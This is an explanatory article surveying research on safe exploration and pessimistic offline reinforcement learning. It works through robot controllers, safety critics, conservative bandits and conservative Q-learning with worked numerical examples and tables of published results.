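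| Assumed bound | Share of true safe zone found | Wrong possibilities, inside true zone | Wrong possibilities, outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% | 0.0 | 5.6 |
| 1.90 | 100% | 0.0 | 8.4 |
| 2.00 | 1.08% | 11.4 | 12.0 |
| 2.50 | 0.84% | 11.8 | 12.0 |

When exploration succeeded, the agent ended with exact knowledge inside its limits. It also learned something about the outside without going there, since the average number of wrong possibilities was about half what it was when exploration failed. But an assumed bound only 16 per cent above the true one stopped exploration almost at once.

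The whole-number grid probably causes the sudden change. Distances between grid points jump from 1.41 to 2, so a bound of 1.90 lets the agent rule out some next states 2 units away that a bound of 2.00 does not. The robot with the strain gauge would have a similar problem if it could lift only whole kilograms. With an assumed rate of 5 units per kilogram, it could use its measurement at 20 kg to certify loads only up to 20.98 kg, so it could never try 21 kg and would stay at its seed.

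How much of the safe zone the agent found also depended on the size of the seed. With exact knowledge of states within 2 units of rest at the start, it found the whole zone, but with exact knowledge only within 1 unit, it found 0.44 per cent. In two other simulated tasks, the method found 52 per cent of the safe zone for a pendulum and 96 per cent for a unicycle avoiding an obstacle. Yang and colleagues are unsure whether safe exploration could achieve more for the pendulum. Shortening the lists as far as possible is computationally intractable in general, so they used an approximation, which may have missed part of the zone.

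Calculations over every state and action become impractical for large systems. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, plan over a short horizon instead. Their agent chooses a plan that is safe under every model it considers plausible, ends in a known safe set, and would take it somewhere informative under at least one of those models. The agent learns something by getting there if that model is roughly right, or from the difference in where it ends up if the model is wrong. They proved that it learns how the system behaves to a chosen tolerance in finite time, with high probability of staying safe and without needing to be reset. The tolerance can't be finer than the noise allows, and the agent still can't discover safe policies that are cut off from the ones it starts with.

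### Paying for exploration out of earnings

None of these guarantees limits how much reward the agent gives up while it explores. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) calculated this loss for a simpler problem. A company has a website that earns a known average amount per visit, μ₀, and K alternative designs that might earn more or less. It can learn how much a design earns only by using it. The company's total earnings must always be at least a fraction 1 − a of what the old design would have earned by then, so a = 0.1 allows a shortfall of up to 10 per cent.

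The constraint works as a running balance. Each use of the old design adds a·μ₀, and each use of a design that yields no reward subtracts (1 − a)·μ₀. When a is 0.1, nine uses of the old design offset one use of a design that yields no reward.

A naive company would use only the old design until it had saved enough to cover the worst possible losses from all its later experiments. Without the constraint, a good learner's regret over n rounds is about √(Kn), leaving out constants and logarithms. The naive method's worst-case regret is √(Kn)/(a·μ₀), so with this method the constraint multiplies the regret by 1/(a·μ₀).

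Wu and colleagues' algorithm mixes saving and experimenting. In each round it picks the design with the highest plausible value. If the account could cover the loss even under pessimistic estimates, it uses that design, and otherwise it uses the old one. Its regret is about

√(Kn) + K/(a·μ₀),

so the constraint only adds to the regret. Take four alternatives, with a at 0.1 and μ₀ at 0.5. Over 10,000 rounds, regret is roughly 200 without the constraint, 280 with this algorithm and 4,000 with the naive method. Over a million rounds, the figures are 2,000, 2,080 and 40,000. In relative terms, the price of caution falls from 40 per cent to 4 per cent.

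Wu and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm can reduce the added penalty by more than a constant factor, even if the company has to meet its target only at the end. The penalty can be much smaller in easier cases, such as when the old design is nearly the best and most alternatives are clearly worse. If an adversary sets the rewards, the smallest penalty they could guarantee is larger, about K/(a·μ₀)², and they don't know whether a better algorithm could reduce it.

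A learner like this gets only a rough idea of its bad options. It stops using a design once the design's highest plausible value falls below that of the best one. At that point, the margin of error on the rejected design's value is still about half the difference in value between the two designs. An unconstrained learner stops for the same reason, so this imprecision comes from pursuing reward rather than from caution.

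### When constraints speed up learning

A safety constraint can even make an agent learn faster. Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, studied a controller that has to keep a position x near zero without using too much effort. The next position is

c·x + b·u + w,

where u is the controller's push, w is a random jolt, and the controller doesn't know c or b. The constraint applies to the expected next position, c·x + b·u, which must stay between two fixed limits.

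Uncertainty adds a lot of regret here because the controller has to leave a safety margin for it. If the controller spends N steps experimenting, its estimates are off by about 1/√N. Without a constraint, an error of that size adds about 1/N to the regret of each later step, so the total over T steps is about N + T/N, which is smallest when N is √T. With a safety margin, the regret per step is proportional to the error itself, and the total becomes N + T/√N. The best N is then about T^(2/3), and so is the regret. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, that is about 10,000, compared with about 1,000 for regret of order √T. Earlier safe methods had achieved only the T^(2/3) rate.

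Schiffer and Janson's algorithm achieves regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and stays safe throughout with high probability. No algorithm can achieve a lower order of regret in general, even without safety constraints. The algorithm experiments for about √T steps and then checks whether the constraint will matter much. If the jolts are small compared with the distance to the limits, the controller has to correct its pushes for safety in only about T^(−1/4) of all steps. Each correction adds about T^(−1/4) to the regret, so the total over T steps is about √T.

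If the jolts are large, the controller has to correct its pushes constantly, and these corrections give it information. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in the first part of the same work, call this free exploration. Suppose instead that the robot always pushes the trolley back in proportion to its distance from the middle of the aisle, with u = −0.5x. The expected next position is then (c − 0.5b)·x, so the robot can learn the value of c − 0.5b but not c and b separately. If that value is 0.5, c and b might both be 1, or c might be 1.5 and b might be 2, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish these possibilities.

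Now a jolt sends the trolley 4 metres from the middle, and the constraint requires the next expected position to be within 1 metre of the middle. The usual push of −2 would leave the trolley at 2 metres under either account, so the robot has to push harder. If it pushes with −3, the expected position is 1 metre under the first account and 0 under the second, so the next reading helps the robot tell the accounts apart. When such corrections make up a steady share of all steps, the error in the estimates shrinks like 1/√t after t steps without any further experiments.

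The cautious controllers that turned themselves off acted more gently as their uncertainty grew. In this problem, by contrast, the jolts keep creating situations where safety requires strong action, and strong action is informative in those situations. A constraint that only forbids heavy lifts does not require strong action. Schiffer and Janson's results also require a starting controller already known to be safe, and cover only one dimension. They expect the slower T^(2/3) rate to carry over to higher dimensions, but leave open whether the faster one does.

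## Safe exploration tested in simulators and on robots

SafeOpt's first test on a real robot used a small drone with four rotors. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned two gains, numbers that determine how far the drone tilts in response to its speed and its distance from a target. Good gains let the drone move quickly and smoothly to a new position one metre away, while bad ones make it unstable.

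The algorithm could choose from 10,000 pairs of gains, including some that Berkenkamp and colleagues knew would crash the drone. It started from one safe pair that made the drone fly poorly. Each five-second trial produced a graded score. The researchers set the safety threshold slightly below the starting pair's score, reasoning that unstable controllers score much worse. The algorithm could try a pair only if the pair's predicted score minus two standard deviations was above the threshold.

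None of the cautious optimiser's 30 trials fell below the threshold, and it found gains that gave a fast, smooth response. It first tried pairs of gains close to the starting pair, then spread out over the safe region, and finally concentrated on the best area. An ordinary optimiser would have started with the pair whose performance was most uncertain, which makes the drone unstable. The paper only describes this comparison and gives no crash counts for the ordinary optimiser.

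The trials also produced a predicted score for all 10,000 pairs, which gave an estimate of where the safe region ends. The paper reports no check of that estimate, which would have required flying the drone with pairs outside the region. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) later separated safety from performance in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, because gains that follow a path closely on average can still overshoot. They also used results from flights at some speeds to choose safe gains for others.

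### Critics that overestimate danger

SafeOpt can handle two gains, but a walking robot's controller may be a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers. One alternative is to train a second network, called a safety critic, to estimate the chance that an action will lead to failure. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) deliberately made their critic overestimate this chance.

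The critic gets only pass/fail feedback. Its training minimises the error in its predictions plus an extra term,

α × (average estimated risk of recorded actions − average estimated risk of proposed actions),

where the proposed actions are those the robot's current policy would choose, and α sets the strength of the effect. Training therefore raises the estimates for proposed actions and lowers them for recorded ones. If an action is equally common in both groups, the two effects cancel, so the overestimate should be largest for actions that the robot often proposes but seldom carries out.

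Before each move, the robot proposes an action and the critic estimates its risk. If the estimate is too high, the robot proposes another, up to 100 times. If no proposal passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent was cautious only in choosing a policy, but here the risk estimate itself is cautious. If the critic overestimates the risk of an action so much that the robot never takes it, the robot can't record the success that would lower the estimate.

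Bharadhwaj and colleagues also derived a bound on how far the robot's reward can fall short of the best possible after T updates. The safety constraint adds a term

K × (sum of the penalties so far) / (ηT),

where η is the learning rate and the penalties are the weights that training puts on risk at each update. K contains the quantity 1 − χ, where χ is the permitted chance of failure in an episode, so a stricter limit loosens the bound. This direct effect is small, since reducing χ from 10 per cent to zero raises 1 − χ only from 0.9 to 1. A strict limit probably slows learning more by keeping the penalties high. If their sum stays bounded, as the paper argues, the whole term still shrinks towards zero, so caution delays good performance without preventing it.

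The experiments used five simulated tasks. A point-like agent and a car had to avoid traps in a maze. A robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without leaving a marked area in another. A four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The comparison methods included an unconstrained learner, one with a fixed penalty for failure, and two other safe methods. The conservative critic cut the failure rate by up to half compared with earlier safe methods, and its final reward was similar or better. Stricter limits led to fewer failures and slower learning, as the theory predicted.

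Even with χ set to zero, the robots failed quite often at first, and failures became rare only after about 500 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that a learner with only a pass/fail signal, like the warehouse robot without its strain gauge, has to fail a few times. The main results cover reward and failures, but not how far the critic's estimates were from the real risks.

A later paper does measure a critic's errors in both directions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compares its critic with SafeFall, an existing predictor of falls, in tests that disturb the robot:

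| Ground | Predictor | Unsafe episodes called safe | Safe episodes called unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | New critic | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| Flat | SafeFall | 16.8% | 1.6% |
| Uneven | New critic | 17.6% | 6.1% |
| Uneven | SafeFall | 24.8% | 1.3% |

The new critic was more cautious, mostly trading missed unsafe episodes for false alarms. On flat ground, its miss rate on unsafe episodes was 8.8 percentage points lower and its false-alarm rate on safe ones was 5.8 points higher. On uneven ground it missed more than twice as many unsafe episodes as on flat ground. These figures use only the last five steps of each episode, when danger is presumably easiest to recognise.

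### Pessimism about a learned model

A safety critic estimates which actions end badly, whereas a model-based learner predicts what each action will do, so it can test plans by calculation before it moves. *ACTSAFE* (2025), by As, Sukhija and colleagues, describes a model-based learner that tracks how uncertain its predictions are. It accepts a plan only if the expected harm stays below a limit in the worst plausible version of the machine. At first, it chooses the acceptable plans with the least predictable results. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to pursuing reward.

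The simplest tests, both in simulation, were swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart. ActSafe explored for ten episodes without causing any harm. A version of it that planned with its single best estimate broke the safety constraint, as did OPAX, which explores without regard to safety. ActSafe then earned less reward than either. On the pendulum, it still covered the range of positions and speeds well, as did OPAX, but only OPAX crossed the safety boundary and got direct experience of the states beyond it.

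In harder tests, a simulated robot used camera images to reach goals, press buttons and push boxes. ActSafe used several neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much they disagreed. It broke the constraint far less than three rival methods and earned slightly less reward than one of them, LAMBDA. When the researchers removed the rewards that guide a robot towards its goal, ActSafe did much better than a learner that simply pursued reward.

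In a sparse-reward version of the cart task, a learner that tried random actions was unsafe at first and still failed to learn a good model, so taking risks was not enough to produce useful data.

Finding the worst plausible version of a machine is usually intractable. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead draws possible versions at random and accepts a plan only if it is safe in all of them, with a small extra margin. This works if at least one version is close enough to the real machine. If each version has probability q of being close enough, the probability that none of M versions is close enough is (1 − q)^M. With q at 1 per cent, 299 versions give a 95 per cent chance that at least one is close enough.

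The number of versions needed grows quickly with the number of quantities that describe the machine's state. Suppose a version has a 1 in 10 chance of being close in each quantity. Then q is 1 per cent with two quantities and 0.01 per cent with four, for which the method needs about 30,000 versions. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice.

Their agent pursues reward, but each plan must also take it through situations where its predictions are uncertain enough for it to learn something. Training stops when no safe plan does this. They proved that, with high probability, the agent can then predict the reward and harm of every plan in its safe set to a chosen accuracy. That set includes every plan that is safe by at least a small margin and connected to the starting plans through others that are also safe by that margin. The stopping rule therefore ensures that the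 agent knows its own abilities well on the safe side of the limit.

In simulation, the agent kept to its constraint in every episode of the pendulum and cart tasks and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked plans only against the average prediction broke the constraint in both tasks. The researchers then tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive round a stack of tyres, and measured harm as the energy the car lost in collisions. Over three repetitions, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the safety limit, while the version that used the average caused more harm. The car experiment used neural networks instead of the Gaussian processes in the proof, and people had to reset the car between episodes.

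### Failing where failure is free

The race car began with a model trained on recorded drives, and the simulated camera-guided robots began with a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which breaking the constraint carried no penalty. The warm-up supplied less than 5 per cent of the robots' data, but their later caution drew on failures from it. According to As and colleagues, a neural network with random starting values cannot realistically ensure safety without some prior knowledge.

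An agent can learn from failures in a simulator. Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe a related method, SQRL, in which the agent visits both safe and unsafe states during pretraining so that its critic learns from both. The warehouse robot could likewise drop as many simulated crates as it needed, and find its simulated limit in seven lifts by halving the remaining range each time. Whether that helps depends on how close the simulated limit is to the real one.

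A robot pretrained with a simulated arm stronger than its real one will discover the error when it drops a crate. If the simulated arm is weaker, the robot will underestimate its own strength, and ordinary experience doesn't correct this. A strain gauge would help, because it would show that the real arm has more spare strength at 50 kg than the simulated one had.

Vignola and colleagues handle this problem by treating a simulator as a first estimate with a known maximum error. The starting policy must be safe for every machine that differs from the simulator by no more than that error. If the robot's limit is 80 kg in the simulator and the engineers assume an error of at most 15 kg, the robot can start with loads up to 65 kg and use its measurements to work up to heavier ones. If they wrongly assume an error of at most 5 kg, the robot may start with 75 kg and fail. If they can't rule out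 an error of 80 kg, it has no safe load to start with.

A simulator may well be least accurate near a robot's limits, where joints slip and tyres skid, because engineers usually have less data from there than from normal operation. As and colleagues included tests in which the machine's behaviour changes after the learner has calibrated its model in a simulator. A more direct experiment would make a simulator inaccurate only near the limits, train a cautious robot in it, and then compare the robot's estimate of its limits with the real ones. No published study seems to have done this.

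### How much caution leaves room to explore

A violation in many benchmarks merely adds to a count, and the robot carries on. In the simulations by Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, the first violation ended the run. A robot had to cross a map with hazards such as craters and quicksand, while random disturbances pushed it off course. The new method allowed for these disturbances when it judged whether a move was safe, and the older method did not. Each also had a relaxed version, which reduced its safety margin by 1 per cent whenever the robot ran out of places to explore, down to a fixed minimum. Each version made 425 runs:

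| Method | Reached the goal | Broke the safety limit | Average states explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 41.8% | 49.8% | 172 |
| Older method, relaxed | 48.2% | 51.3% | 180 |
| New method | 70.4% | 6.8% | 267 |
| New method, relaxed | 88.5% | 9.9% | 321 |

The robots that broke the limit most often explored least, because their runs ended early. The safest version also explored less than its less strict counterpart, because it sometimes ran out of places it could certify as safe. Exploration was greatest somewhere between these extremes. The number of states visited is an imperfect measure of learning, though, because a robot that takes a long route to the goal also visits more states.

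Shinde and colleagues also had a simulated arm push between containers that looked identical but weighed anything from 0.25 to 5 kg. The arm couldn't see the weights, but it got graded feedback about them by measuring how far each container tipped. Over 55 trials, the older method got across safely 36 per cent of the time and tipped a container too far 51 per cent of the time. The new method succeeded in 82 per cent of trials and tipped a container too far in 4 per cent. When it assumed slightly more randomness, it never tipped a container too far, but its success rate fell to 76 per cent. A real arm then did the same task with snack cans containing rocks and foam. It succeeded in both arrangements the researchers showed, while an arm that headed straight for the goal knocked cans over.

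Murali and colleagues recorded the size of their agent's certified safe set over time, which shows more directly how its map of its limit grows. Their algorithm estimates safety by averaging nearby readings, which takes far less computation than a Gaussian process. They compared it with an older method that stops expanding its safe set once the best available plan leads back inside that set. On a randomly generated grid, the new algorithm needed more steps but certified safe squares in less computing time. Both methods reached about the same best reward, so their rewards gave little indication of how much of the safe area each had mapped.

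On a simulated patch of Mars, the older algorithm made one unsafe move and the new one made none. The paper reports that the new algorithm certified nearly three times as many squares, 1,979 against 674. But 1,979 is more than the 1,600 squares on the map, so the ratio may be unreliable.

The local average also limits how closely the algorithm can approach the true boundary. With the paper's settings, its margin of error never falls below 0.08, however many readings it takes. The safety limit on Mars was a slope of 29 degrees, whose tangent is 0.55. Subtracting 0.08 leaves 0.47, the tangent of about 25 degrees, so on evenly sloping ground the algorithm could certify almost nothing steeper as safe.

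### Caution that comes from disagreement

In all these methods, the designers specify what counts as unsafe. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent could work out for itself which action is cautious. In their first task, which also appeared in a 2021 version of the paper, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten actions name a digit and earn 1 point if correct and nothing otherwise. The eleventh, which is like a request for help, always earns 0.25 points, but nobody tells the agent that it is special.

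The researchers trained 2,000 neural networks to predict the rewards. The networks' predictions are similar for familiar digits and for the eleventh action, but may differ for images unlike any in their training. To choose a policy, the algorithm repeatedly draws N networks and improves the policy's result under the k networks that predict the worst outcomes for it. It plans for the worst of 20 predictions when k is 1 and N is 20, and for the average when k equals N. Changing k therefore changes how cautiously the agent acts without changing the networks, and so without changing its beliefs.

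The most cautious version asked for help with 2 per cent of familiar digits, 68 per cent of letters and 89 per cent of pictures of clothing. A policy based on a single network asked for help with only 1 or 2 per cent of the letters and clothing. When the cautious agent labelled a letter as a digit, the letter usually looked like a digit, such as "o" or "s". These rates come close to a test of whether the agent knows its own limits, because they cover both tasks it could do and tasks it couldn't.

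The result depended on how the agent planned. Those figures are for an agent that works out a separate policy for each image. When it used the same networks but had to find one policy for the whole collection and prepare for the worst average result, it asked for help with only 29 per cent of the clothing.

The agent also needed some training data to become cautious, but more data did not always make it more cautious. With 1 per cent of the training images and some noise in the rewards, planning for the worst case did not make the agent ask for help more, because the networks had not yet learned that help reliably brings a reward. With 10 per cent, such planning increased requests for help more than it did with all the images, perhaps because more data made the networks agree more, even about unfamiliar pictures.

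Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained agents on a simulated driving task with obstacles only in the ditches, then tested them with obstacles on the road. The cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, while the others drove at nearly full speed. Some of the networks had generalised from collisions in a ditch to collisions on the road. The agents received no feedback in the new situations, so these experiments show caution after learning and can't show whether it would have slowed learning.

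### What the benchmarks don't score

Most of these studies report how much reward the agent earned and how often it broke a constraint. They seldom report how accurately it could predict its own failures, and some of the exceptions do so only in part. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), whose critic learned from recorded data, gives both of the critic's error rates, but only for actions the trained agent chose, leaving out those it avoided.

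A fuller test would be easy to run in a simulator. The researchers would stop the robot's training, record its predicted chance of lifting each load from 1 to 100 kg, and then have it attempt them all. They could repeat the test on an incautious robot with the same amount of practice and compare the two robots' prediction errors, separately for loads below and above 70 kg.

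## Pessimistic learning from recorded data

Robots in safe-exploration experiments gather most of their data by acting. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent instead has to work out a policy before it acts, using a fixed dataset of the situations other agents or people faced, the actions they took and the results. The approach is attractive in fields such as healthcare and robotics, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous.

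An agent that learns only from recorded data breaks nothing during training, but it can't check anything either. Suppose the warehouse robot is new and can learn only from an older robot's records of lifting crates of up to 50 kg.

### Why untried actions look too good

Many of these methods learn a Q-value for each action in each situation, which predicts the total reward if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy. The training target for a Q-value is the recorded reward plus the Q-value of the next action. The reward and the next situation come from the records, but the learner's own policy chooses the next action, and the records may contain no example of it. In that case, the target depends on the neural network's guess at that action's Q-value.

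Some guesses are too high and others too low, but the policy picks the action with the highest guess. If ten untried actions are all worth 50 and the guesses have random errors with a standard deviation of 10, the highest guess will be about 65 on average. The learner then treats the situation as worth 65, so it also overestimates the actions that lead there, and further training can enlarge the error.

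Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, who designed a widely used remedy, point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that an ordinary agent corrects such errors by trying the action and seeing what it is worth, which an offline learner can't do. If the older robot earned more for heavier crates, the new robot's network may predict that a 90 kg crate would earn most of all. One attempt would disprove this, but the robot makes none during training. A fixed set of records can therefore leave both overestimates and underestimates uncorrected.

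Kumar and colleagues trained policies on three datasets from a simulated one-legged hopping robot, then compared each policy's predicted reward with the reward it earned. When they used the common safeguard of training two networks and taking the lower prediction, the predictions were too high by 3.7 million, 15 million and 26 trillion. Taking the lowest of 20 predictions still left overestimates of between 2,470 and 885,000.

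### Subtracting for uncertainty

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, contrasts two ways of handling uncertain values. Agents that learn by acting usually raise their estimates where they are uncertain, which leads them to collect data there. An offline learner can't collect more data, so the same optimism would lead it to choose actions it knows little about. Offline methods therefore lower uncertain estimates by a penalty that shrinks as the amount of data grows.

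Suppose the records contain 100 trials of option A, with an average reward of 0.6, and four trials of option B, with an average of 0.7. The learner values each option at its average minus 1/√n, where n is the number of trials. It values A at 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and B at 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so it chooses A. This is reasonable if it can't change its choice later, because four trials are weak evidence.

Now add an option C, with an average of 0.22 from 2,500 trials, and calculate the average plus 1/√n as well:

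| Option | Trials | Average | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| B | 4 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| C | 2,500 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

A learner that stores only the low end of each range has 0.20 for both B and C, so its memory doesn't show that C is bad and B is merely untested. A learner that stores both ends can make the same cautious choice of A and still have a record that B might be the best of the three.

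The difference starts to matter once the agent can act. If it has only the low ends and always picks the highest, it will keep choosing A as long as A keeps returning about 0.6. It will never try B, so B's low end will stay at 0.20. This resembles the hot stove effect, even though B never had a run of bad luck.

An agent that has both the low and high ends of its estimates could decide to test B. If B's average stays at 0.7, its low end reaches 0.5 after 21 more trials. If B instead yields 0.3 in every further trial, its high end drops below A's after ten, and the agent can give up on it. The agent would earn 3 fewer points over those ten trials than if it had used A. If B is worth 0.7, switching to it gains 3 points in 30 uses.

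### What the penalty does to values outside the data

Counting trials is easy for three options but hard for a robot with a camera, which never sees exactly the same picture twice. Conservative Q-Learning builds the penalty into the network's training instead. To the usual measure of prediction error, it adds

α × (average Q-value of the actions the policy would choose − average Q-value of the actions in the data),

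where α sets the strength of the pessimism. The safety critic that Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained uses the same term with the sign reversed, to raise estimates of risk.

The effect is easiest to calculate when the learner keeps a separate value for every action. Each update then lowers an action's value by

α × (p/d − 1),

where p is the probability that the policy would choose the action and d is the action's share of the data. Say the older robot gripped crates from the side 90 per cent of the time and from above 10 per cent, and the new policy would use each grip half the time. With α at 1, the update lowers the value of gripping from above by 4 and raises the value of gripping from the side by 0.44. If the older robot had never gripped a crate from below, no recorded result would hold that value in place, and the penalty would keep pushing it down. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*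 (2020), a tutorial, describes the recorded actions as anchored by their data in a way that untried ones are not.

Kumar and colleagues proved, for simple kinds of value function, that a large enough α makes the policy's predicted value lower than its true value with high probability, though the predicted values of some individual actions can still be too high. They also proved that the method makes the predicted gap in value between recorded and unfamiliar actions larger than the true gap. As in the safety critic, the pessimism is in the stored estimate.

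That estimate was still far more accurate than the alternatives for the actions the policy takes. On the three hopping datasets, Conservative Q-Learning underestimated its own reward by 7 to 43 points, while the ensembles overestimated theirs by thousands or more. This is evidence that pessimism can improve an agent's self-knowledge, although the comparison leaves out the actions the policy avoids, whose estimated values the penalty distorts most.

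The policies were also better, often earning two to five times as much reward as those from earlier methods. Trained on 1 per cent of the recorded play from the Atari game Qbert, the method scored 14,012, while the best alternative scored 384. Pessimism doesn't reduce the experience available to an offline learner, since the dataset stays the same however pessimistic the learner is.

### Learning without one's own mistakes

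In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein linked pairs of kittens so that one walked around and the other rode in a carrier that followed the first one's movements. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten that walked learned to use its sight properly.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set up the same arrangement with two game-playing programs. The active agent learns from its own play. The passive agent trains on the same batches of the active agent's experience, in the same order, and plays only when tested. The two agents have the same network design but start from different random weights, and both use a standard form of Q-learning with no penalty on untried actions. The researchers ran the pair on 57 Atari games for up to 200 million steps of play.

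The passive agent generally failed to learn to play well from data that had been enough for the active agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in an average of more than 75 per cent of the situations that the active agent met in each game. Their value estimates tended to be similar for the actions the active agent favoured but were less closely related for the others. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive agent greatly overestimated some values, and the errors grew during training.

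A second version removed the difference in starting weights. Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent, copied it, and stopped the original from learning. The original kept playing, and the copy kept learning from that play. The copy began as a good player, and its data came from a policy identical to its initial one, yet its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

The researchers ran several checks to narrow down the cause. When they trained the passive agent towards the active agent's targets instead of its own, the overestimates disappeared, but most of the performance gap remained. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse. When they trained only the last layer of its network passively and shared the rest with the active agent, the passive agent played as well as the active one. They concluded that the main problem was that a flexible network generalises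 wrongly about actions that are rare in its data.

The passive agent came closer to matching the active agent when the active agent chose actions at random more often. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one, made no real difference, presumably because it added few new actions to the data. A larger store of past play slowed the passive agent's decline but did not prevent it.

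The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50 per cent.

The passive agent wasn't cautious. It often overvalued unfamiliar actions and chose them when the researchers let it play, so this result doesn't prove that an agent has to take risks to learn. The passive agent's data contained plenty of mistakes, but the active agent had made all of them, so the data did little to correct the errors of the passive agent's own network. A cautious agent that acts sees the results of its own choices, so it can correct such errors about any action it is permitted to take.

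The experiments do suggest that caution can do indirect harm. If the older warehouse robot never tried anything unusual, its records would probably be poor training data for the new one. However, Ostrovski and colleagues varied random play rather than safety. They concluded that learning from fixed data is unstable, but made an exception for learners with strong constraints, and a pessimism penalty is one such constraint.

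### When a pessimistic learner starts to act

*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the quality of the dataset limits how well an offline policy can perform. Engineers therefore often let the agent keep learning by acting, but its distorted value estimates can then cause problems.

Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) studied this change in *Cal-QL*, using a simulated task in which a robot picks up an object and places it elsewhere. After training on recorded data, four offline methods each reached about half of the best possible score. Once the robot began to act, three improved slowly, but Conservative Q-Learning first got worse and needed a large amount of new experience to return to its earlier level. Its recovery coincided with a jump in its Q-values from far too low to roughly the right size.

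Suppose, for example, that the robot's usual grip is worth 60, but pessimistic training has set its estimated value at 10. If the robot then tries a clumsy grip worth 30, that grip looks like an improvement, and the robot switches to it. The robot is too ready to change because training made it pessimistic about everything, including what it already does well.

Cal-QL puts a floor under the pessimistic values by no longer pushing a policy's value down once it falls below the average reward of the behaviour in the data. This takes a change to one line of code, which replaces Q in the penalty formula with the larger of Q and the data's average value. If the older robot's behaviour was worth 40 on average, the value of the usual grip stays at about 40 or more, so the new robot no longer prefers a grip worth 30. The floor does not protect against a bad grip worth 45. Nakamoto and colleagues call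 values with this floor calibrated, although such values can still be well below the true ones. Their method did best on 9 of 11 tasks.

Another approach is to keep the offline policy and discard the value network. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares agents that keep their offline value network with agents that start a new one when they begin to act. The new network's values rose quickly, while the old network's stayed low. The new network was also more accurate throughout the online phase, so even a good deal of fresh experience didn't remove the old bias. The paper attributes the low values to the many poor attempts in the data, whose low rewards spread to the estimates for earlier actions. Since these methods had no explicit penalty, an agent can become pessimistic just by training on an unsuccessful predecessor's data. *Online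 Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a compromise that adds a second value network and trains it on both old and new data before the main online phase.

Which of these approaches is best depends on the case. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, propose that an agent should preserve the better of the policy it learned offline and the behaviour in the dataset, while staying flexible enough to learn. The results strongly agreed with their predictions in 45 of 63 cases and were the opposite of what they predicted in 3.

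### Storing more than the low number

Other researchers have built learners that keep a range of estimates and decide how cautious to be when they act. Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a network that takes a required level of confidence as an extra input. It outputs the highest lower bound on an action's true value that should hold with that confidence. Requiring more confidence lowers the bound.

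In the earlier example, this amounts to multiplying the penalty by an adjustable number c. A is worth 0.6 − 0.1c and B is worth 0.7 − 0.5c, so the agent prefers B once c falls below 0.25. Hong and colleagues' agent adjusts its confidence level while acting, based on which level's predictions best fit what it observes. They tested it in a small grid world with lava, where 30 per cent of moves went astray in the recorded data and 15 per cent in the test. With a strong penalty, Conservative Q-Learning kept to the longer path that was most common in the data. The adjustable agent became less cautious over ten runs and ended up on the shorter path.

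The adjustable agent's average gains on 17 Atari games were modest. With 5 per cent of the recorded play, it scored 110 and Conservative Q-Learning scored 106, where 100 is the score of a standard game-playing program. A version with a fixed confidence level also scored 106, so the gain seems to come from adjusting that level.

The difference was larger once the agents could go on learning by playing. For this, Hong and colleagues also trained upper estimates. Their rule picks the action with the highest upper estimate, but only from actions whose lower estimate is at least a set fraction of the best lower estimate. The agent would try B rather than A if that fraction were 0.4 or less. In each of five games, Conservative Q-Learning improved less than both the new method and REM, a method that averages many value estimates. Part of the reason is that Conservative Q-Learning started two of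 the games with high scores and had less room to improve. But on Qbert, where both it and the new method started at 111, it reached 119 and the new method reached 140.

In *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022), Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues argue that an agent with incomplete data should change its behaviour as it learns which of its hypotheses is right. In one of their tests, an agent has to escape from a room with four doors, three of them locked. A photograph indicates the right door, but the agent sometimes misreads it. When that happens, an agent with a fixed policy tries the same locked door for ever, however pessimistic its values are. The adaptive agent has several value networks and gives less weight to those whose predictions fail, so it tries another door. It often escaped even when only one of its networks had read the photograph correctly. Ghosh and colleagues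 also proved that in some problems the best fixed policy does far worse than the best adaptive one.

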